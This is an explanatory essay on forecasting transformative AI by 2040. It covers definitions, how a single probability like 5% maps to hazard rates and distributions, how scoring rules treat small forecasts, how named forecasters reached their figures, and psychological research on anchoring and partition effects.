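# Small probabilities of transformative AI by 2040: how intuitive estimates become numbers, and how far their imprecision matters

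## What a 5% chance by 2040 claims

An AI timeline is a person's view of when artificial intelligence will cross some threshold of ability or effect, expressed in full as a set of probabilities spread over future dates. Governments, grant-makers, researchers and people choosing a career use timelines to decide how much to prepare and how soon. Nobody can measure the date in advance, so most timelines start as judgement, and people who plan around advanced AI often reduce theirs to one small probability. An illustrative example, not taken from any particular forecaster, is "There is a 5% chance of transformative AI by 2040."

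The claim contains an event (the arrival of transformative AI), a deadline (the end of 2040) and a credence, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability (5%). The event causes at least as much trouble as the 5%, because two people who give the same figure may have quite different futures in mind. The date of the estimate also matters, because the deadline was 22 years away at the end of 2018 but is only 14 years away at the end of 2026.

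### The event

The term "transformative AI" owes its usual meaning to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. The rough one covers any AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The detailed one lists three routes, any of which is enough:

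- AI systems become able to do, unaided, everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that people later credit with driving such a change.
- AI systems become able to do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at roughly what it costs to employ people.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology built around AI becomes the main driver of such a change.

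Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other.

"Transformative AI" means a bigger change than the term suggests. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended size, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars did. He added that he and his colleagues meant that an impact of this size might be more or less "locked in" by the forecast date, and did not necessarily expect the world to have felt it by then. On that reading, a forecast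 of transformative AI by 2040 could be correct even if the economy still looked fairly familiar that year.

Some definitions of transformative AI require less change than Karnofsky's. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes three levels, all involving practically irreversible change. "Narrowly transformative" AI changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI brings change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is the scale Karnofsky's definition requires. Someone who expects AI to matter about as much as electricity could consistently give the middle level a high probability by 2040 and Karnofsky's event 5%.

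Forecasts often use two related terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys of AI researchers, and its definition varies between surveys. Müller and Bostrom, whose questionnaire appears in an appendix to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), asked about a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents to a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), estimated when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This last definition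 is much stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, and a forecaster could reasonably give it a 5% chance by 2040 while giving theirs several times that.

Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be a mostly less restrictive concept than AGI or HLMI, since a system that greatly sped up science could transform the world while lacking many human abilities. If so, transformative AI should be more likely than either by any given date. But this holds only if the forecast is about when AI will have an ability. The rough definition requires the transition to have begun, and firms, regulators and customers can delay that for years after the ability exists. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts ability and use separately. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. It then gives a 50% chance that less than ten years will pass between that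 point and AI actually doing half of those jobs. Adding the two medians gives roughly 2044, though medians do not strictly add, so the chance by 2040 is well above 50% for ability and probably below 50% for use. *Toby Ord on Where AGI Timelines Go Wrong* (2026), an interview with the Oxford researcher, lists this confusion, forecasting "could" instead of "will", among the common mistakes.

A sharper definition would only partly fix the problem. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, because hikers can plan for the cloud from below but can't name the step at which they entered it. He notes that a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 already counted current systems as AGI, and on a definition that loose the chance by 2040 is close to 100%. His own threshold is AI capable of taking over the world if its aims went wrong, and of doubling the rate of scientific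 and technological progress. A commenter objected that milestones like these are vague and could be reached at different times. Ord agreed, but replied that precise definitions have drawbacks too. Anyone who forecasts when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs must guess how hard the last 1% will be, including jobs that people reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons, and that guess has little to do with when a plan needs to have produced results. This is a fair point about planning, but if the event is vague, honest people could disagree in 2040 about whether the thing they gave a 5% chance had happened.

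### From a credence to a yearly rate

A 5% chance of transformative AI by 2040 describes how strongly a person expects it to arrive by then. It is not a counted frequency, because transformative AI will arrive once or not at all. Philosophers often explain such degrees of belief, called credences, through bets. A person with a credence of 5% would think 5 dollars a fair price for a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the event occurs. Bets are an awkward test here because transformative AI might drastically change the value of money, so an urn works better. The person considers the arrival of transformative AI by 2040 exactly as likely as drawing the one black ball at random from an urn of twenty balls.

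The 5% is a cumulative probability, so it covers arrival at any time up to the end of 2040, not just in 2040 itself. It also assumes that the event has not happened yet. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* makes this condition explicit for a similar forecast, where "AGI by 2036" is short for AGI by 2036 given no AGI by 2020.

For many decisions the more useful quantity is the hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in the next year given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard is the same every year and call it *h*. The chance of getting through 14 years without the event is (1 − *h*)^14, and the statement sets that at 95%. So

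*h* = 1 − 0.95^(1/14) ≈ 0.0037,

or about 0.37% a year, roughly 1 in 270. At that rate the median wait, the time by which arrival becomes as likely as not, is about 189 years, which takes it past the year 2200.

Few people who say "5% by 2040" would accept that they expect to wait until the twenty-third century, as a constant hazard implies. A constant hazard suits events like earthquakes, where a year without one does little to bring the next one closer. Someone who thinks AI research is cumulative will expect the hazard to start low and climb, so they need a different curve. A common choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the wait is never negative and has a long tail of late dates. A contributor to the discussion thread *What's a good probability distribution family* called it a good first guess whose tails are too thin at both ends.

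A lognormal distribution has a median *m* and a spread σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. With σ = 1, about two-thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 2.7 of the median in either direction. The earliest 5% of the probability falls before *m* × e^(−1.645σ). Setting that equal to 14 years gives *m* = 14 × e^(1.645σ), so the median depends only on σ.

| Curve through 5% by the end of 2040 | Median wait from end of 2026 | Chance by end of 2031 | Chance by end of 2100 |
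|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 32 years | 0.01% | 95% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 73 years | 0.4% | 51% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | 165 years | 1.0% | 30% |
| Constant hazard | 189 years | 1.8% | 24% |

Every row is consistent with a 5% chance of transformative AI by 2040. The person in the top row is nearly certain that a child born now will see transformative AI, but sees almost no chance of it in the next five years. The person in the bottom row thinks the child will probably never see it, yet considers it over a hundred times more likely in the next five years than the person in the top row does.

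A forecaster could also reach 5% by giving a 90% chance that AI of this kind is not feasible at all, and even odds that it arrives by 2040 if it is feasible. The chance of arrival by 2040 is then 10% of 50%, or 5%. This forecaster has no median arrival date, because they think AI of this kind will probably never arrive. They have no average date either, since, as *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* points out, the expected arrival time is infinite or undefined for anyone who gives any probability to AGI never arriving.

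A single year is no more informative than a single percentage, and may be less so, because listeners do not know whether it is the mode, the median or some other point in the distribution. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) titled their scenario *AI 2027*, and later added a note that 2027 was their modal (most likely) year at the time of publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Ord describes a more recent distribution of Kokotajlo's for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median is 2030, and its 10% and 90% points are 2027 and some time after 2050. Someone could fairly summarise this distribution as "2028" or "2030", and most listeners would take either to mean give or take a year.

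Two forecasts with the same median can give different probabilities to the near term. MIRI's *New Paper: "Predicting AGI"* introduced a working paper in which Fallenstein and Mennen argued for a Pareto distribution, a curve with much of its weight on early dates and a very long tail. They used it to model the wait until people have a clear idea of how much work remains before AGI. They concluded that it calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed curve with the same median, such as a normal one.

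The easy remedy is to ask for more points. If the person who said "5% by 2040" adds "and about 50% by 2100", the lognormal that fits both has a spread close to 1, and the second row of the table roughly gives that person's timeline. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, then fitted a gamma distribution, another skewed curve, to them. But Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, observes that fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves both require judgement.

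### The date of the statement

A 5% chance by 2040 becomes a stronger claim as the deadline approaches. At the end of 2018, it implied a constant hazard of 0.23% a year. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, a forecaster who kept that rate would then give only a 3.2% chance by 2040. If they still say 5%, they have raised their yearly hazard by more than half, perhaps without noticing. A forecaster with the narrow lognormal (σ = 0.5) can keep saying about 5% without changing their mind, because almost none of that probability fell before 2027.

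Other people's beliefs have moved much further. Ord, drawing on an essay by Helen Toner, recalls that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant roughly 10 to 20 years, and a "long" one meant no sign of AGI within 30 years, if it came this century at all. At that time, 5% by 2040 was a cautious estimate that still took the subject seriously, a little below the 10% or more within 20 years that Karnofsky gave in 2016. By late 2026 it is a dissenting view. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, researchers' aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Of the thresholds in the survey, this was the one expected to come latest. For HLMI the aggregate gave 50% by 2047. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account of the next round, reports a 50% date of 2042, based on researchers' answers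 from December 2024. Ord, who warns against betting everything on early arrival, puts his own median for transformative AI at 2038.

An estimate of 5% could still be right, but a person who gives it now should explain why, which nobody would have asked them to do in 2018.

### What 2040 could teach

Whether or not transformative AI arrives by the end of 2040, the outcome cannot prove a 5% forecast right or wrong, because 5% allows for both. The usual test of a forecaster is calibration, which means that events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. Checking this takes a long record, so a single forecast about transformative AI cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. Even with 100 unrelated forecasts at 5%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect five to come true but could easily see two or eight by luck.

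Scoring rules assign a score to even a single forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting arrival as 1 and non-arrival as 0. The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, taken here to base 2 so that the units are bits. Lower is better on both.

| Forecast | Brier, if it arrives | Brier, if it does not | Log score, if it arrives | Log score, if it does not |
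|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 6.64 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.0025 | 4.32 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. If a forecaster's true credence is 5%, reporting 5% gives an expected Brier score of 0.0475, and reporting either 0% or 10% gives a slightly worse 0.05. The Brier score distinguishes poorly between small probabilities, and even if the event happens, it barely separates 1% from 5%. In that case the logarithmic score separates them widely, and it gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0%.

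If transformative AI arrives by 2040, a forecaster who said 50% will have given that outcome ten times the probability that a 5% forecaster did, so the evidence will favour the 50% forecaster by 10 to 1. If it does not arrive, the evidence will favour the 5% forecaster by only 1.9 to 1 (95% against 50%). An observer who initially trusted both equally would end up 91% confident in the 50% forecaster after an arrival, but only 66% confident in the 5% forecaster after a non-arrival. Non-arrival by 2040 would therefore be a poor reason to dismiss the people who had said 50%.

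Fourteen years of waiting would most likely provide almost no evidence about whether 5% or 10% was the better forecast. Arrival by 2040 would favour the 10% forecast by 2 to 1. Non-arrival, which is far more likely under both forecasts, would favour the 5% forecast by only 1.06 to 1, moving an undecided observer from 50% to about 51% confidence in it.

Evidence that arrives before the deadline can change forecasts more. In November 2026 Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, revised their forecasts after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. They were forecasting the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the best human ones. The most bullish of them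 had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. All of them now expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance for 2027 somewhat under 50%.

How much such news should change a 5% estimate depends on the reasoning behind it. The forecaster who thought the technology 90% likely to be infeasible should move most of the way to 50% on good evidence that it is feasible. Someone whose estimate was low because they expected slow progress should look instead for news about speed. A person who assumes the same small chance of arrival every year, as with an earthquake, is using a model that includes neither feasibility nor speed, and would have to abandon that model before either kind of news could change the estimate.

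## How individual forecasters reached their numbers

### Karnofsky's 10%

Most published estimates come with no explanation of how they were reached, but a few forecasters have described their reasoning. Karnofsky gave one of the fullest accounts in his 2016 essay defining transformative AI. Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and part of his case for this was that transformative AI might plausibly arrive within 20 years. He put the probability at 10% or more, a view he called moderately robust, and was highly confident that it was at least 1%.

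He used "robust" to mean that further investigation would be unlikely to overturn the answer. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough inquiry would end at 10% or higher, and highly confident that it would end at 1% or higher. These are forecasts about where an opinion would end up, separate from the forecast about AI. Someone can think 10% is the best estimate today and still expect to give 3% or 30% in a year.

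Karnofsky first looked at expert surveys and hardware trends but found them of little help. He suspected that most survey respondents had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were friends of his, early in their careers, and he acknowledged that they were not a representative sample. They and three other young researchers drew up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people can do and AI systems could not yet reproduce. The list was not obviously long. Some of the problems looked as if they might share solutions, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's own probabilities pointed to at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

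Karnofsky's percentage came largely from his advisers' judgement. A list of unsolved problems can make transformative AI look close or far off, but somebody still has to decide that this means a probability of 10% rather than 3% or 25%.

He checked his 10% figure in two ways. First, he considered how the inquiry might have gone differently, and concluded that a longer and more varied list, or more pessimistic advisers, could have led him to a much lower figure. Second, he compared transformative AI with other developments that might have looked about as likely before he investigated. He gave 5% or less to meat grown from stem cells becoming competitive with ordinary meat within 20 years, and the same to an extremely effective drug against a broad range of cancers. The comparison shows that he was not giving 10% to every dramatic possibility, though it can't establish that 10% was right.

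Outsiders could not repeat the exercise, because the conversations were undocumented and the list was unpublished. Karnofsky accepted that the essay would not be highly convincing for that reason. He also wrote that there was no solid basis for estimating the likelihood, and then that he could find no solid justification for going below 10%. A sceptic could reply that there was no solid justification for going above 5% either. Both statements can be true, so the choice between 5% and 10% depends on who one thinks bears the burden of proof.

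### Baumann's 1 to 2%

In late 2018 Tobias Baumann argued against the claim that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving within ten years, a bolder claim than Karnofsky's. He thought the chance was at most 1 to 2%. His main evidence was the pace of research. He reasoned that if AGI were that close, groundbreaking results should be appearing all the time, but he had seen nothing comparable since AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. He also didn't expect a sudden jump, because the speed of cars and the power of computers had mostly improved smoothly under heavy investment. He thought more money might speed up progress somewhat, but AI was already attracting plenty of it, and it is harder to find more talented researchers than to increase funding.

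Baumann also disputed a common argument for 10%, that nobody knows what will happen and so nobody should be confident either way. He asked why ignorance would justify 10% for AGI but not for advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe or the collapse of the global financial system. Anyone who assigns 10% to enough such events will end up nearly certain that something extraordinary will happen within ten years, which history does not support.

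If *n* events are independent and each has a 10% probability, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9^*n*. Baumann's four examples give 34%, and reaching 95% would take 29 events. At 1.5% each, 29 events would give about 35%.

This is a good argument against giving 10% to everything, but it leaves open whether AI deserves 10% while most of the other candidates deserve less. One commenter argued roughly this in reply to Baumann, saying that there is a lot of relevant data on nuclear war and financial crises and little reason to expect new risks there, whereas people really are ignorant about AGI. The commenter also thought 10% sounded about right for nanotechnology. Karnofsky had rejected the argument from ignorance two years earlier. He wrote that being unable to show that a probability is very low does not make it reasonably high, and gave his investigation as the reason his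 own 10% was different.

### From ten years to twenty

Another commenter agreed with Baumann about the next ten years but noted that Karnofsky had been talking about twenty, and suggested that 1 to 2% in ten years might translate to 5 to 10% in twenty. This would require a much higher chance in the second decade than in the first. If the chance were the same every year, 1% in the first decade would become 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% over two decades, and 2% would become 3.96%.

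A cumulative probability that rises from 1% after one decade to 5% after two implies a 4.0% chance of transformative AI in the second decade, given that it didn't arrive in the first. A rise from 2% to 10% implies an 8.2% chance. In both cases, the chance in the second decade is about four times the chance in the first, which means growth of about 15% a year if the yearly chance rises steadily. The table applies both assumptions to Baumann's figure, starting from the end of 2018.

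| Yearly chance | By end of 2028 | By end of 2038 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1–2% | 2–4% | 2–4% |
| Growing by about 15% a year | 1–2% | 5–10% | 7–13% |

Baumann's picture of smooth progress fits a rising rate better than a constant one, but nothing he wrote implies a fourfold increase, and the commenter gave no reason for it. Someone who accepted everything Baumann said in 2018 could therefore have put the chance of AGI by 2040 anywhere from 2% to 13%. Choosing 5% would have meant assuming a particular growth rate, perhaps without realizing it.

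### Much higher and much lower

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has guessed about 15% for a "singularity" by 2030 and 40% by 2040. If it has not happened by 2030, those figures imply a 29% chance in the following decade, or about 3.4% a year. An estimate of 5% by 2040, counted from the end of 2026, implies a constant rate of only 0.37% a year.

Christiano's guess puzzled a reader, because he had also written that transformative AI was more likely to be years away than decades, with a real chance of months. Christiano explained that he was counting those years or months from the point where AI has a large effect, such as adding 10% to GDP, rather than from the present. They ended with a transformation on the scale of an economy that doubles every year or two. He thought AI was still far short of the starting point.

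In June 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He based the early dates on trends, chiefly METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. If those trends continue, AI passes human level at around the early end of his range. He added that qualities that are harder to measure, such as awareness of a situation, feel as if they are improving about as fast. His reasons for the late dates include the possibility that AI progress stalls, a "residual uncertainty" that he is wrong about everything, and a wish to leave room for the views of intelligent people who expect much slower change.

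The yearly rates implied by his three points show how he combines the two kinds of reasoning. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his chance of arrival is about 17% a year for the first eighteen months, then roughly 6% a year until 2045. This drop makes more sense if he gives weight to both the possibility that the trends are right and AGI is imminent, and the possibility that they are misleading and it could take decades. Someone who trusted only the trends would hardly expect the chance to fall by two-thirds in 2028.

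Alexander also gives roughly 2031 as the date in his "modal" scenario, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. He assigns the years from 2028 to 2034 less than 4% each on average, but assigns 25% to the eighteen months before them. He may have just meant a typical scenario. Readers can notice the tension only because he gave percentages.

At the other extreme, a contributor to an effective altruism forum put the chance of AGI by the end of 2034 "significantly below" 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. AGI seemed to them much less likely than a third-party candidate winning a US presidential election, and they had used 0.1% as the chance of such a win. In November 2025 they looked for a better figure and found that the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight had given the independent candidate Evan McMullin a 1 in 5,000 chance in 2016, so they lowered their ceiling on AGI to match. FiveThirtyEight's figure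 rested partly on an arbitrary 10% chance that the House of Representatives would choose McMullin if neither main candidate won a majority.

A critic asked why better odds for one politician should make AGI five times less likely. The contributor replied that their opinion of AGI had not changed, only its translation into numbers. That defence is coherent, but it means the figure depends heavily on which event AGI is compared with. The contributor also compared AGI with being struck by lightning, which has a risk of about 1 in 135,000 over nine years, and thought AGI was even less likely in that time. This gives an upper bound 27 times lower than the election comparison did, although the contributor's feeling about AGI was much the same.

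The contributor conceded that probabilities far below 0.1% are hard to grasp intuitively, and said that two people with the same gut sense of a candidate's chances might write down figures that differ by a factor of 100. Nobody in the exchange offered a solution. A very low figure also leaves almost no room for error in the forecaster's reasoning. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that their case against AGI by 2034 is badly mistaken, and a 10% chance of AGI by then if it is. That possibility alone contributes 0.1%, five times the stated ceiling.

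At first the contributor also claimed more than 95% confidence in the range from 0 to 0.02%. Another commenter pointed out that this counted the uncertainty twice, since a probability already expresses doubt about whether the event will happen. The commenter suggested that it would make sense instead to claim 95% confidence that ten times as much study would still leave the estimate within the range. Karnofsky made this kind of claim about his 10%.

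### Other people's opinions

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes his own view from the one he would hold after deferring appropriately to other experts. In a 2026 comment, he gave about a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He said these figures were closer to his own view. Deferring would widen his distribution and make the median later, but it would also raise his probability of very early automation. He admitted that he could not fully separate the two views, because his own had come from talking to many people.

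He reports the undeferred view to avoid what he calls deference cascades. Suppose Ann's own estimate is 30%, while Ben and Cara would each say 10% on their own. Ben averages his estimate with Ann's and announces 20%. Cara averages hers with the mean of the two announced figures and announces 17.5%. A newcomer who averages all three announcements gets 22.5%, although the mean of the three original estimates is 16.7%. Ann's opinion carries almost two-thirds of the weight in the newcomer's average, and the three forecasters seem to the newcomer to agree fairly well.

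Some forecasters base their numbers partly on other forecasters' views. Alexander says he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Within that group, he favors Eli Lifland's later dates over Daniel Kokotajlo's earlier ones, partly because he tends to agree with Lifland in conversation and partly for what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons". Ajeya Cotra, whose own forecasts have been influential, says she now defers heavily to Greenblatt and people like him because they have more hands-on experience with the best systems. Someone who treated the forecasts of Alexander, Lifland, Cotra and Greenblatt as four independent estimates would be counting some of the same evidence more than once.

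Baumann also questioned who should count as an expert. People who believe AGI is close are more likely to spend years thinking about it, so the people who have thought most about timelines will tend to have short ones. A commenter suggested listening only to those who had come to the subject from other causes. Another replied that this would still leave out anyone who studied the question for 20 hours, decided it was unimportant and moved on without writing anything. Baumann himself asked how many people would believe in short timelines if they were right, and how many if they were wrong. He thought there were fewer believers than he would expect if short timelines were right, but was less sure whether there were more than he would expect if they were wrong. This is the correct comparison, but it requires guessing both expected numbers.

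In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering), Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. New models had beaten his expectations several times in a row. He had also built tools that let AI systems work for long periods with little help, and had watched them complete programming projects that would take months of human labour. But he still found the systems' judgement poor and thought it was improving more slowly than their other abilities.

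Moving from 15% to 29% means that he treated the new evidence as a little over twice as likely if automation arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. Someone who started at 5% and found the evidence equally strong would have ended near 11%.

Greenblatt expected his guesses to shift with more thought, calling them "pretty reflectively unstable". They had shifted before. In February 2025 he gave 25 to 50% for full automation within four to eight years, which seems to mean about 25% by early 2029. If so, his figure for roughly the same date fell to 15% and then nearly doubled, all in little more than a year.

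### Refusing to give a number

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that stating probabilities can make a forecaster's thinking worse. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he criticizes the habit of starting from a convenient figure, such as the computing power of the human brain, and then widening the range around it. He argues that the figure keeps shaping the estimate even if it has nothing to do with when AGI will arrive. He prefers to leave the possibilities vague until they begin to narrow, which he expects to happen for AGI only shortly before it arrives.

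He has also declined to turn his intuitions into probabilities, fearing that the result would be "stupider than my intuitions" if he put any weight on it. This concern has some merit, because people can draw on far more in an intuition than they can put into a model, and an intuition can help them notice when a neat calculation has gone wrong. The contributor who changed an AGI estimate because of Evan McMullin shows the risk of letting a number override intuition.

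One reader defended the refusal by comparing the situation to a yearly game of Russian roulette with an unknown number of bullets. The reader argued that working out the year of your death would be nearly useless, and that it would make more sense to look for a way out of the game. But the reader conceded that the plan for getting out might depend on how much time was left, in which case the player would need at least a rough estimate.

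In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a writer known as Tsvi worries that probabilities contribute to information cascades, in which people copy a belief and then take its popularity as further evidence. Tsvi also says that probabilities hide the reasoning behind them. A probability of AGI by some date mixes things the forecaster has thought about with things they have not. For example, any such forecast depends on how many people will be doing original AGI research in 15 years, and Tsvi has no idea what that number will be.

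Tsvi then gives numbers anyway, calling them "butt-numbers": 3 to 10% in the next 10 to 15 years, another 40 to 45% over the following 45 or so, and a median of about 2075. Tsvi raised the first figure to allow for mistakes in the model. The forum contributor with the 0.02% ceiling made no such allowance. Tsvi also gives a reason for each figure, which readers can dispute. For example, the second period gets more probability per year because AI seems to lack some necessary ideas and nobody knows how many.

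Yudkowsky refused to state a number, but he admitted that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. That median is hard to reconcile with a probability of only 5% by 2040, because at least 45% would then have to fall within less than a decade. Critics complained that he attacked other people's clear forecasts without offering his own. A defender replied that he had plainly called one prominent forecast, with a median of 2050, too late for AGI. His view is therefore roughly known, but not precisely enough to score its accuracy.

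Yudkowsky's own history is a good argument for making specific forecasts. In 1999, as a teenager, he wrote that the most realistic date for an AI capable of improving itself beyond human control was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. Both predictions failed. He credits their plainness with letting him notice that he was wrong, where a wide, respectable-looking distribution might have hidden the same bad reasoning. A distribution can also be shown to be wrong, though it takes more than one forecast, while a forecaster who gives no numbers can avoid the test indefinitely.

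Numbers also let people see how much they disagree. The forum contributor at first resisted giving a number, but relented because vague language was not getting the message across. "Extremely unlikely" might mean 5% or one in a million. Christiano's 15% by 2030 is at least 750 times the contributor's ceiling for 2034, even though Christiano was forecasting a more drastic event and allowing less time for it. Both could have called AGI soon "possible but far from certain", which would have hidden this disagreement.

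None of this answers the worry about cascades, and a widely repeated 5% could mislead more people than a widely repeated "unlikely". Greenblatt's habit of reporting his own view separately helps, provided readers notice which view they are reading. Giving reasons with the number, as Tsvi did, also helps, because a reader who disagrees with one reason can work out how to change the number.

### The steps they share

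For all their differences, the forecasters who ended up with a figure went through much the same steps, though not always in this order and not always all of them:

1. They chose an event and a deadline. The deadline was often a round number of years away.
2. They looked for evidence about how fast AI was improving or how much was left to solve. This made the event feel near or far but did not produce a percentage.
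3. They found a percentage to match the feeling by comparing it with something else, such as a cancer drug, a list of other upheavals, an election, their advisers' figures or their own previous estimate.
4. They extended the figure to other dates, usually without saying whether they expected the yearly chance to rise, fall or stay the same.
5. They adjusted it for the possibility that they were wrong and for what other people believed, sometimes without being able to tell how much of their view was already borrowed.
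6. They rounded the result and said how far they trusted it, with phrases ranging from "moderately robust" to "butt-numbers".

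## What experiments show about turning a feeling into a probability

Psychologists have studied for half a century how people turn a feeling into a percentage, which is the step forecasters explain least. Most of their experiments use questions with known answers, such as how many people die of a given cause, so that they can measure the error. People's answers depend a good deal on how the experimenter asks for them, especially when the probability is small. Even so, good forecasters' exact figures contain real information, and rounding them makes the forecasts less accurate.

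### Anchors

An anchor is a number that pulls a person's estimate towards itself, even if it has nothing to do with the question. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known demonstration, from 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who saw it stop at 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and people who saw it stop at 65 gave 45%.

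Anchors can also be true and relevant. In *Judged frequency of lethal events* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1978), participants estimated how many Americans died each year from various causes. Some first learned that car accidents killed about 50,000, and others that electrocution killed about 1,000. The electrocution group generally gave lower estimates for the other causes.

People can feel that they have made up their own minds about a probability even when the first number they heard influenced their estimate. Someone who hears "10% by 2040" and finds it too high may lower it to 5%, but if they had first heard "one in a thousand" and found it too low, they might have raised it to 1%.

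### How the question divides up the future

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Spelling out the parts of an event, which psychologists call unpacking, raises its judged probability. For example, people think a death is more likely to be from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than from "natural causes", though both phrases cover the same deaths. Unpacking the alternatives to an event lowers its judged probability.

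Participants might take a detailed description as a hint that the event is likely. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. People had no reason to take a digit from their own phone number as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Adding detail to an event can raise the probability people give it, even when the detail makes the event narrower. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations that year. The second group gave higher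 probabilities, although its event was a special case of the first group's.

People will therefore probably give a lower estimate if asked only about "transformative AI by 2040" than if the question lists the three routes in Karnofsky's definition. A detailed story about how AI gets there could raise their estimate further, even though each added detail makes the story less likely to come true.

Breaking an argument into steps can have the opposite effect. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of several premises. Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the result. Someone who gives every premise 60% gets about 22% from three premises and 5% from six. He adds that using very few premises can also mislead,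 by hiding how many separate things must all happen.

People's probability estimates also depend on the categories they are given. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that answers tend towards an equal probability for each category in the question. They suspect that people typically start with equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know.

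In 2003 Fox and Rottenstreich showed that slight changes of wording could shift people's estimates merely by suggesting different ways of dividing up the possibilities, without stating the categories explicitly. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a preregistered replication, confirmed most of their findings, though with weaker effects and no consistent support in two of the tests. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same shift in people's upper and lower limits, so asking for a range instead of one number doesn't remove the problem.

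*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a weighted average of the person's real support for an event and a prior belief that divides probability equally among the categories. Suppose someone's evidence alone would lead them to 2% for transformative AI by 2040, and the equal division has a weight of 10%, a figure invented for illustration. They would state 6.8% if the only categories were "by 2040" and "not by 2040", but 3.8% if "by 2040" were one of five categories.

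| Categories offered | Equal share for "by 2040" | Stated chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
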